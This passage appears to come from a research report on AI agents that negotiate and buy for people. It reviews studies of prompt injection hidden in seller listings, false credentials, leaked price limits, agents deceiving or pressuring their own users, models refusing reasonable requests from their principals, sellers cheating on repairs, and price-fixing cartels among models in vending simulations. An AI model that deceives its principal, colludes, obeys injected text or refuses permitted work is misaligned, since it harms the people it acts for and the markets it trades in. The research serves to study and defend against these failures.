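The null result from Project Deal is harder to reconcile with theirs, since people in Project Deal did choose their own bargaining style. Part of the difference may be that the prompts came from Claude's interviews, so people who were bad at writing prompts did not have to write them. If so, a good interview could reduce the inequality that machine fluency creates. Project Deal may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

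An experiment could settle much of this by collecting prompts from a few hundred people and running each one on a weak and a strong model against the same opponents. It would show whether outcomes differ more between prompt writers than between models, and whether the strong model narrows the gap between writers by making better sense of vague prompts. Adding a group of people who are interviewed by a model would test whether the interview helps those who write the worst prompts.

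### Letting the agent come back with questions

A user does not have to think of everything beforehand if the agent can ask during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 runs with eight models and seven bargaining games, such as selling a bicycle and dividing camping supplies. In one condition, the agent had a written description of its user's private information, such as preferences and constraints. In the other, a second model had that information and played the user. The agent could talk to this user before the negotiation and at any turn during it, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The agent on the other side always worked from a written description.

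Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. When the user took part only in the opening conversation, the gain was 7.0%. There was no gain (−0.3%) when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

The written description already contained the user's private information, so missing information can't explain the gain. The user's guidance seems to have changed how the agents bargained, and their opening offers were more aggressive on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% in a game about dividing $100. There was no significant gain in the two games closest to a book swap, where players divide several kinds of goods and value them differently. In a simple sale with a fixed surplus, much of the advantage would probably cancel out if both agents had a user to consult.

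The study may understate the value of consulting the user in real deals, where the written description would leave things out. It may also overstate how useful the answers would be, because the simulated users had their preferences in front of them. A real person may not know whether they care about drawers until they see the desk.

How useful consultation is also depends on what the agent tells its user. Pan and colleagues used another model to analyze the transcripts and found that agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. A seller who wanted at least $50 would accept that offer without knowing it was too low. Other agents claimed to have sent counteroffers that they had not sent, or told the user to object within two minutes when there was no time limit. The users could not see the agents' conversation,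 so they had no way to check.

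## Manipulation and deceit between agents

A seller's agent has a motive to mislead the buyer's agent, because the seller gains from the buyer's mistakes. It can make false claims, for example that the desk is solid oak or that another buyer is on the way. It can use prompt injection, perhaps by hiding an instruction in the listing for buying agents to choose this desk and stop searching. It can also get the buyer's agent to reveal private facts, especially the buyer's $70 limit.

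False claims about the deal can mislead the buyer's agent, but it can counter them by checking the facts. Injected text can make the agent follow someone else's instructions, even if it knows a great deal about the furniture being sold. The seller's agent may also learn the buyer's limit without lying, simply by asking.

### What a leaked limit costs

If the seller's agent in the desk sale had learned the buyer's $70 limit, it could have held out for $68 instead of settling for $50. A buyer's agent authorized to spend $70 should accept that price rather than leave with nothing. The buyer's gain would fall from $20 to $2, and the seller's would rise from $10 to $28. A buyer who checked the purchase afterwards would see a price within the limit and a desk that matched its description, so the loss would be easy to miss.

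A competing quote reduces the damage when a seller knows the buyer's original limit. If the buyer's agent already has a $55 offer for an equally good desk, the seller can't get more than $55.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well 13 models keep their principals' secrets. Each agent had a private brief from its principal and talked to a counterpart that probed for information, flattered the agent or invented deadlines. In their example, a car seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and wants both the minimum and her eagerness kept private. Asked for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, take it or leave it, and the agent accepts, although this is $500 below the minimum, and adds that the seller is pretty motivated.

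Nine of the 13 models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in at least 53.6%, almost always because they refused reasonable requests from their principal, such as to summarise the principal's notes. The nine better models leaked a withheld fact in 12% of runs on the main set of cases and in 18% on cases that Li and Shi wrote later. The three that refused too much leaked in 3% and 1%. Li and Shi tried better prompts and extra training, and each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes, but the result does not make such products look good.

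Leaks also happen without pressure. According to Li and Shi, *MAGPIE* (2025), a test in which agents work together on a shared goal, found large leaks even when the instructions named the facts to keep secret. *MAGPIE* also counts hints as partial leaks, since a hint may be all a counterpart needs.

An agent can give its limit away without mentioning it. Suppose a buyer's agent opens at $45, offers $50 next, and plans to reach its limit in five equal steps. A seller who knows this pattern can work out that the limit is $70, which is $45 plus five steps of $5. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, measured this in 3,000 simulated negotiations, with private budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three standard prediction programs, trained on earlier negotiations, estimated the budget to within 5% of the range (apparently $300 either way) in 82% to 83% of cases. Guessing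 the middle of the range every time would be that close in about 10% of cases.

That accuracy is probably close to a worst case, because Rani's agents followed a formula that raised their offers to the budget in the last round, which makes the budget easy to work out. Language models concede in a less regular pattern.

### False awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues tested the other two routes in Magentic Marketplace by changing the descriptions that businesses show to buying agents. One version was an honest control. Others contained false awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, or warnings that rivals might make the customer ill. Two more contained prompt injections. The basic injection was disguised as a system instruction to choose the business, and the strong one as an emergency alert, with made-up scandals about competitors.

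The measure was the average number of payments, out of three, that went to the dishonest business. The control matters because an honest business also receives some payments.

| Buying model | False credentials, reviews and fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect, though accounts differ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted about half of restaurant payments |
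| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Diverted up to all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Clear increase from credentials and reviews | Diverted up to all payments |
| Qwen3-4b | Clear increase from credentials and reviews | Diverted up to all payments |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The Gemini figure is an inference. Gemini's average payment fell to 1.6 out of 3, apparently the amount still going to honest restaurants, which would leave 1.4, or 47%, for the dishonest one. The evidence on GPT-4.1 is also inconsistent. The full paper groups it with the resistant models, but a chart caption in a shorter account by Bansal and colleagues describes it as far more vulnerable than Gemini. The text of the shorter account also describes Claude Sonnet 4 as completely resistant, but its chart covers Sonnet 4.5.

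Bansal and colleagues set out to compare markets with much and little competition, but they report results only from a competitive market. Their results therefore don't show whether a dishonest business gains more when it has few rivals.

The test also measured where payments went but not how much customers lost. By the study's own scoring, a customer who values a suitable meal at $20 loses that full amount when the payment goes to an unsuitable restaurant at the same price, but loses nothing if the dishonest restaurant is suitable and charges no more. The strong injection is also hard to interpret because it combined a fake instruction with false claims about rivals. An agent might have avoided those rivals because it believed the claims, without obeying any instruction.

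### Stranger claims and newer models

Models may resist familiar tricks better than odd ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a model generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics using ideas from 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from climate science to Soviet history. The tactics included invented treaties, fake emergencies and made-up technical limits on what the buyer could pay. The buyer's agent used them to haggle over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer.

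Without the tactics, neither of two GPT-5 agents took a loss in 1,000 negotiations. With them, the seller's agent accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.5% of negotiations when it ran on GPT-5, 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B. According to a note in the article, the GPT-5 version was GPT-5.1.

These rates probably understate the danger. They include only outright losses, so a tactic that pushed the price from $6 to $4.10 would not appear. They also average over thousands of tactics, most of which presumably failed, whereas a dishonest buyer would reuse the few that worked. On the other hand, a few lines of ordinary code that reject any price below $4 would have prevented every loss the study counted, though not a sale at $4.10.

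Results on newer models are less reassuring than Sonnet 4.5's resistance might suggest. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests whether an agent acts in its user's interest when the other party has its own goals and private information. Microsoft tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but in the marketplace negotiations most gave away almost the entire surplus, even with defensive instructions. They were also vulnerable to false authority, social proof, fear of loss and prompt injection from hostile counterparts.

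This looks inconsistent with the Magentic Marketplace results, where the strongest models barely reacted to the same tactics. The difference may come from the task, since a buying agent in Magentic Marketplace could turn to another business after reading a dishonest description, while a negotiating agent has to keep answering the party trying to manipulate it. It may also come from the measure. Payments reflect which seller an agent chose and surplus reflects the price it got, so a model that ignores a fake award can still get a low surplus by negotiating badly.

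### Services the buyer cannot judge

A buyer can measure a desk when it arrives, but some services are hard to judge even afterwards. If a boiler breaks down, the owner may not know whether it needed a new valve or a new heat exchanger, or which of them the engineer fitted. Economists call such services credence goods and distinguish three ways a seller can cheat. Undertreatment means replacing the valve when the heat exchanger has cracked. Overtreatment means replacing the exchanger when only the valve was faulty. Overcharging means replacing the valve and billing for the exchanger.

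Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, set up a repair market with GPT-5.1 agents, four as sellers and four as buyers. Half the buyers' problems are big and half are small. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer. The small repair costs the seller $2 and fixes only small problems, while the big one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. Each seller posts a price for each repair and knows which one every buyer needs. The buyers see only the prices, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

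With no rules, a selfish seller will always do the small repair and charge for the big one. A buyer who expects this has a 50% chance of getting $10, so at a price of $3 the buyer expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 3 = $2, just enough to take part. GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal planned to cheat this way, but they charged about $8, so a buyer would expect to lose $3. In markets held only once, no buyer bought from them.

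A liability rule that required sellers to solve the problem brought every buyer into the market and eliminated undertreatment, but sellers still overcharged when they could. Sellers charged about $8 for either repair, so buyers gained $2, less than the $5 that economic theory predicts when selfish sellers compete under this rule.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, without the liability rule. Prices fell, and by the fourth round almost all buyers were taking part. In some of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which is a private form of reputation, since nobody saw other buyers' experiences. The table compares the results with an earlier experiment in which people played both roles:

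| Sellers | Undertreatment without reputation | Undertreatment with reputation | Buyer's earnings per round without reputation | Buyer's earnings per round with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | $1.21 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% | $1.61 | $2.87 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | $2.50 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | $5.55 | $4.42 |

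Reputation helped buyers when sellers had no stated goal, but hurt them when sellers had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Buyers facing these selfish sellers would have done better to stay out of the market. They could have stopped using sellers who had cheated them, but they chose mainly by price and kept buying. Public ratings might work better than private memory, but Erlei and Meub did not test them.

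Another rule, called verifiability, allowed sellers to charge only for the repair they had done. In the human experiment without reputation, it raised the market's efficiency, the share of possible gains achieved, from 13% to 34%. But with GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated goal, it lowered efficiency from 47% to 9%.

The buyers' reasoning explains some of this. In one set of markets where buyers and sellers met only once, sellers charged $4 for the small repair and $7 for the big one. They earned $2 on a small repair and $1 on a big one, so they had a reason to do only small repairs. A buyer who noticed this would expect to earn 0.5 × 10 − 4 = $1 and stay out, but every buyer took part.

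Telling sellers to care about fairness almost eliminated undertreatment, but businesses are unlikely to give that instruction. Without reputation, those sellers roughly broke even, while sellers with no stated goal earned about $2 a round.

The study tested one model, and the agents were prompted to behave like participants in an experiment and find a strategy. Choosing a dishonest option in a game between "Player A" and "Player B" is quite different from lying to a customer, so the cheating rates may not apply to real repairs. The buyers' mistakes are easier to accept as genuine, because nothing in the game rewarded them for overlooking the sellers' incentives.

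### Fixed fields

The simplest defence against hostile text is to block free text. If agents exchange only a price, a date and a few standard details, a seller cannot invent an emergency or inject instructions, and a buyer's agent cannot mention its spending limit.

Liang and Xu found much the same bargaining patterns, with slightly less agreement and surplus, when their supply-chain agents could send only structured offers. Nobody was trying to trick these agents with text, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of the restriction. In a market where many sellers lie, the restriction could easily be worth a small loss of deals.

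Fixed fields suit standard goods better than second-hand furniture or catering, which vary more. A form for desks may have fields for width and price but none for whether the drawers slide properly. The operator of a restaurant market could add a field for live music, but not one for every question a customer might have.

Some structured offer formats still include free text. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, requires a strictly structured record for every offer, including a message that the other side can read. A written rule prohibits the agent from revealing its reservation price in that message. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an experiment on what bargaining agents should know about each other, uses a similar layout with a decision, a price, a public message and private reasoning. Software can easily check offers in these formats, but a seller can still use the message to lie,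 inject instructions or ask for the buyer's reservation price.

Removing the message would not stop false entries either, since a restaurant could still tick "live music" when it has none. In Erlei and Meub's study, sellers showed buyers only two prices and still planned to cheat almost every time unless their instructions told them to care about others.

### Checked credentials

False awards and reviews work only if the buyer's agent treats them as true. A market operator could confirm awards with the bodies that grant them, tie reviews to completed purchases, and mark everything else as unverified. Bansal and colleagues call trust systems essential for markets whose agents can be manipulated, but they did not test one.

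Checking sellers costs money, which burdens small sellers most. A $5 check would matter little to a restaurant with 10,000 orders a year, but it would take half of the $10 that the desk seller gains from a single sale. New businesses without awards or reviews would also look worse next to established ones. An operator could pay for the checks and recover the cost from everyone, but honest sellers would then pay for precautions against dishonest ones.

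Verified identity seems to work better when the buyer can also verify the service. In Erlei and Meub's markets, when sellers had to bill for the repair they had done, letting buyers recognise sellers raised the earnings of buyers facing selfish sellers from $1.93 to $2.29 a round. Without that billing rule, recognition cut those buyers' earnings to $0.87. A credential also describes the seller rather than the particular deal, so a highly rated restaurant can still promise live music on a night when it has none. That is one reason to keep a spending cap as a backstop.

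### Keeping the limit away from the model

A principal could keep its negotiating agent from revealing a price limit by not telling the agent what the limit is. For example, a buyer could give the agent a target of $50 and leave the $70 limit with a separate program that approves or blocks each deal. No published experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with an agent that knows the limit, so its drawbacks can only be inferred.

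The main drawback is lost deals. If the seller's final offer is $60, a model that knows only the $50 target may walk away, although the buyer would have gained $10. The model could ask the program whether $60 is acceptable, but every answer reveals something about the buyer's limit. If the program says yes to $60 and no to $72, the model learns that the limit is between those figures, and the seller may then get the model to repeat them. The program could answer only about offers the seller has actually made, and allow only a few questions per negotiation. These restrictions reduce the leak but make some good deals fail.

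Instructing the model to keep the limit secret takes less work, but Li and Shi found drawbacks. When they gave agents seven rules for protecting their principal, the better models still failed in up to 20% of runs. Stricter models leaked less, but they also refused ordinary requests from their own principals.

A counterpart can still infer an agent's hidden budget from the pattern of its offers. Rani's remedy is to add random amounts to the offers, large at first and shrinking as the deadline approaches. This reduced the prediction programs' accuracy from 82–83% to between 33% and 40%. Part of the drop occurred because the programs had trained on offers without any randomness, and they would probably recover some accuracy if trained on randomised ones. The randomised offers also never exceed the true budget, so a counterpart who sees many of them can notice the ceiling.

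The randomness lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 43% more rounds. For a desk buyer who gains $20 from each successful purchase, the lost deals cost 0.066 × $20, or about $1.32 per attempt. A leak that raises the price from $50 to $68 costs the buyer $18, so the protection would pay for itself if it prevented such a leak in more than about one attempt in 14.

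Rani also reports that randomising left the quality of deals slightly better than before. The measure, the agreed price divided by the agent's private limit, rose from 0.890 to 0.908, but it is a poor guide for buyers. A higher ratio would be better for a seller with a minimum price, but it means that a buyer with a budget pays 90.8% of it instead of 89.0%.

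## Agents that cooperate at their principals' expense

A seller's agent that resists every trick can still sell too cheaply. In the desk sale, the buyer's agent might mention that its buyer is a student furnishing a first flat, and the seller's agent might then sell the desk for $42 when the buyer would have paid $50. Nobody lied, and $42 is above the seller's minimum, but the seller gets $8 less because the agent was too accommodating.

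Agents can also cooperate too well with their rivals. If three people are selling equally good desks, the buyer's agent can use one quote to bring down another, unless all three sellers' agents hold out for $68. Those agents are serving their own principals at the buyer's expense, though the sellers also lose a sale if the buyer's limit is $60. Economists call this collusion, and call it tacit when sellers keep prices up by watching and responding to each other, without any agreement.

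An agent could become too accommodating because its training rewarded pleasing people, or keep prices high because it deals with the same rivals every day, even if no one told it to collude. Agents built on the same model might be prone to both problems, since each deals with a counterpart that reasons much as it does.

### The "fellow Claude"

In Project Deal, an agent acting for an employee, Shy, advertised 19 ping-pong balls. The agent of another employee, Mikaela, offered $3 and explained that Mikaela had said it could buy itself one gift for under $5. Shy's agent expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude" and accepted. The deal was part of the real run, so Shy brought in the balls, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

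Mikaela's agent did what she wanted, since she had allowed the gift and the price was within her limit. If either agent disloyally favored another copy of the same model, it was Shy's, but the published exchange can't show that because it includes no asking price or rival offer. If Shy's agent accepted $3 from another Claude but would have held out for $4 from anyone else, it cost Shy a dollar. Researchers could test for this by having the buyer's agent identify itself as Claude in half the negotiations over an item and not mention it in the other half.

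Some principals also want a generous agent. Mark, a Project Deal participant, said his buyers would be coworkers and he wanted them to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Conceding on price was part of what he asked for, and the re-runs of Project Swap suggest that principals lose little by giving such instructions.

Helpfulness training could make an agent concede when its principal has not asked it to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the second phase of a model's training as aiming to maximise people's satisfaction with its responses. In a negotiation, most of the messages the model answers come from the other side, so a habit of satisfying whoever wrote last would favour the counterpart. This is a plausible explanation for the surplus that agents gave away in Microsoft's tests, but poor bargaining skill would produce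 the same result. Comparing one model before and after that phase would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Two sellers and no messages

Fish and colleagues studied tacit collusion in a 300-period market with two sellers, each with its own pricing agent. Each unit costs $1 to make. In every period, each agent sets a price, then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents can't send messages, and nobody tells them the rival is software. Their main instruction is to maximise long-run profit.

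A seller's appeal to customers at price *p* is *A*(*p*) = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25), which falls quickly as the price rises. If the rival charges *r*, the seller sells

100 × *A*(*p*) / (*A*(*p*) + *A*(*r*) + 1)

units, where the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. These are the resulting profits for one period:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
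| Both charge $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| First charges $1.66, second $1.92 | $41.0 | $20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. When both charge $1.92, the first seller can earn an extra $7.2 by cutting its price to $1.66 for one period. But if the rival responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the first seller loses $11.5 in every later period. A patient seller therefore keeps its price at $1.92. Someone selling a single desk has no later profits to lose, so this reason for keeping prices high applies only to repeated sales.

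The main experiment used GPT-4 and two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit was important and told the agent not to undermine it. The other told the agent that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits under the first version were close to the monopoly level, while prices under the second averaged $1.69, about halfway between competitive and monopoly prices.

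In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Its prices averaged $1.79, 22% above the competitive price, so the effect remained after two years of progress. They also report the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the notes that each GPT-4 agent left for itself between periods. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about four cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

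In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first version cut its own next price by about one cent on average. That would hardly deter a seller that stood to gain $7.2 from undercutting. Reluctance to start a price war may therefore explain more than punishment does, although an average over ordinary price changes could miss a sharp response to a large cut.

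In another test, the two sellers had different versions of the instructions. The agent told to protect profitability charged more, but the one told about undercutting earned more. An agent that helps keep prices high can also be too accommodating, because its principal loses sales to a less cooperative rival.

### Sellers that can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave sellers a way to communicate. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Five selling agents and five buying agents traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and Agrawal and colleagues take the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. Each agent could trade one lot a round, so they could trade at most 150 lots in total.

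In most conditions, sellers could message each other once a round. In some runs, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep healthy profit margins. In others, a monitoring agent read the sellers' messages and limited them to five characters if it found clear collusion. The sellers below all ran on GPT-4.1. Their combined profit divided by their average margin is roughly the number of lots sold.

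| Condition | Average price | Sellers' combined profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, but their sales seem to have fallen by almost half, and they earned less. Buyers paid more per lot and got fewer lots, so coordination probably hurt both sides. The comparison is uncertain because each condition had only ten sessions and the error ranges for price and profit overlap. Pressure had a much clearer effect on price, and monitoring did almost nothing to reduce that effect.

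After the monitor restricted their messages, some sellers sent a single "~" or "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as signals to hold or lower prices. Limiting agents to fixed fields doesn't stop sellers from coordinating, because they can still signal through their prices, as the two-seller experiment showed.

The same study compared sellers that shared a model with a mixed group, and the results don't show that copies of one model collude more than a mixture does. Sellers all running on GPT-4.1 got an average of $91.44, those all running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got $88.63, and the mixed group got $89.37. The Claude sellers lowered their prices more readily to make a sale, which helps buyers but could hurt the sellers' principals. The mixed group had the highest combined profit, $638, but the ranges again overlap.

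*Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports that every model tested in eight-round auctions used the message channel to agree on price floors, without any suggestion to collude. Agents can also collude without fixing a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves.

### Price floors in a vending simulation

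Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. In its Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The model with the highest final bank balance wins.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. Its rivals were Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 claimed to be coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often.

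Claude Fable 5 reversed that improvement. In five Arena runs in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them concerned coordination.

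Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It finished behind both rivals, so colluding doesn't seem to have helped it.

In the latest published round, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed, all buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If the three machines had split sales evenly and customers always bought the cheapest drink, that one-cent cut would have nearly tripled Sol's profit until the others responded. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were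 AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were, so loyalty to a known copy of itself can't explain why a model joined the agreement.

### Prompts, simple markets and few sellers

The prompts may have caused these high prices. This objection applies most to the Arena, where agents were told to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. For another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of the model's system card. But the model matters too, since GPT-5.5 refused every proposal in the same Arena runs in which Opus 4.8 accepted them. In the two-seller market, the prompt affected how far prices rose, but they still rose. Telling agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later changed almost nothing ($1.685 against $1.689).

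In auctions, however, the agents' profits depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids bring higher profits, but only 0.6%, close to the zero expected under competition, when reminded that higher bids win more often. So replacing haggling with auctions would not rule out collusion among bidders.

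The markets were also simple. In the two-seller market, costs were fixed, no new competitors entered, and a formula determined what customers bought. High prices survived random changes in demand and a quality difference between the products, but the experiments did not test whether they would survive a cheaper seller entering.

The number of sellers may matter more. In a textbook market with identical goods, *n* sellers that keep the price high each earn *M*/*n* per period, where *M* is the monopoly profit. A seller that undercuts takes almost all of *M* once and earns nothing after the price war begins. If sellers discount future profits by a factor *d* per period, keeping the price high is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *d*), which is more than undercutting earns only if *d* is above 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.98 for fifty. Language models may not follow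 this logic, since instructions about patience barely changed their prices, but none of these experiments tested a market with dozens of sellers.

The results are therefore most relevant to markets where a few firms compete day after day, such as airlines on one route. They have little bearing on a private sale of a used desk, where the seller may never meet a rival's agent again. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but this doesn't show that the tools have raised fares.

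### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case under it needs some understanding between separate parties. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but firms may still adapt on their own to prices they observe. High prices alone don't prove an agreement under either law.

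The agents in the two-seller market only watched prices, so they would probably fall outside both rules. Companies whose agents emailed each other a $2.15 price floor would find it much harder to avoid liability, because under US law the agreement itself is the offence, even if the agents later sold at $2.14.

It is less clear when a company is responsible for an understanding that its software reached without being told to. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". They also cite the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that self-taught collusion may be very hard to prosecute because companies may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned.

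Asking a model whether it would collude is not a reliable way to detect collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it said it would not. Messages and written reasoning are better evidence, and agents can leave far more of both than human conspirators do. A company could search its agents' emails for mentions of a price floor, but tacit collusion may leave no evidence except a series of high prices.

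## How limits on an agent's authority are written, enforced and made binding

The buyer in the desk sale set a limit of $70. In most of the experiments, a limit like this was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. A principal can also set the limit in the software that controls the money, or sign it so that the seller and the payment companies can check it.

### One purchase with the limit in two places

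Suppose the seller's agent offers the desk for $66 and adds $9 for delivery, a total of $75. If the limit is only in the prompt, the buyer's agent has to apply it. It may add the two figures and refuse, or it may decide that the limit covers the desk but not the delivery, or give in when the seller's agent mentions another buyer. If it accepts, the payment goes through, because the linked card works for any amount the bank allows, and the buyer finds out from the bank statement.

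The best bargaining agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests exceeded a stated budget in 2% to 3% of cases. At 3%, someone whose agent makes 20 purchases a year would have a 46% chance of at least one breach in that year. Most real purchases would be easier than those tests, which included budgets too small for any deal.

Now suppose the buyer has also set a $70 limit in the wallet the agent pays from. The agent can still accept $75, but ordinary code in the wallet compares the charge with the limit and rejects it. The seller's agent can't change that result through its messages, because the code checks only the amount. The buyer's agent has to get the total down to $70 or look for another desk.

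According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, Mastercard introduced a product in June 2026 that lets a business set what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent used it to buy digital services.

A wallet can check a payment's amount, payee and date, but not the width of the desk. Its limit protects the buyer only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card saved in a web browser. Even if the wallet refuses a charge, the seller may claim that the buyer owes the money if the agent has already replied "agreed, $75".

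### What the buyer signs under AP2

A seller can't see a limit inside the buyer's wallet, but a mandate, which is a signed record of what a principal has authorised, can be checked by other parties' software. Google announced a scheme for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three types in the first version: intent, cart and payment mandates.

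*Agentic Payment Protocol* sets out version 0.2 of AP2, which has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, approving one particular basket. If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and sign both closed mandates. If the buyer will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance and the agent signs the closed ones later.

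Suppose the buyer's agent has found three suitable desks and the buyer is about to leave for work. The agent drafts conditions for buying any one of the three for at most $70 by Sunday. The buyer's phone displays the conditions on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. The buyer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs an open checkout mandate that lists the desks and an open payment mandate that sets the price limit and the deadline. Both contain a public key that matches the agent's secret key, so only the agent can use them.

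The agent then haggles, and the seller accepts $50. The seller signs the basket, and the agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of that basket, a short code that changes if anything in the basket does. Several parties then run checks, which AP2 requires them to do in ordinary code:

- The seller checks that the agent approved the exact basket the seller signed, and that the desk is on the buyer's list.
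- The company that holds the buyer's card details, and the card network where one is involved, check the signatures and confirm that $50 is within the limit. They then release a payment token.
- The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.

If the agent had accepted $75, it could still have signed a closed mandate for that amount, but the card company would have had to reject it. AP2 lets the company respond by asking the buyer to approve the basket personally. The checks are this strict because, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so AP2 treats every language model, including the buyer's own agent, as a potential attacker.

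### Where AP2 fits a haggle badly

AP2's defined conditions for a basket are a list of permitted sellers and a list of item codes with quantities, so it suits shops better than second-hand furniture markets. It has no built-in condition for "any desk narrower than 120 centimetres", although developers can add conditions if they specify how software should evaluate them. Without a custom condition, an agent searching an open market must either return to the user for a signature once it has a shortlist, or carry a mandate that limits how much it can spend but barely restricts what it can buy.

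No equivalent mandate records whether the seller's agent had permission to go below $40. The seller's signature shows only that the seller offered the basket. The seller would need a separate check, such as a program that blocks the signature on any basket under that price.

A limit on each payment also does not limit the total. An agent that has been tricked could use one open mandate to sign for two desks at $60 each. AP2 prohibits a second attempt until the first has been rejected, but it lets payment companies refuse overlapping mandates without requiring them to, so part of the protection depends on code on the agent's side. AP2 does have a budget condition for repeated purchases, but it works only if someone keeps a running total.

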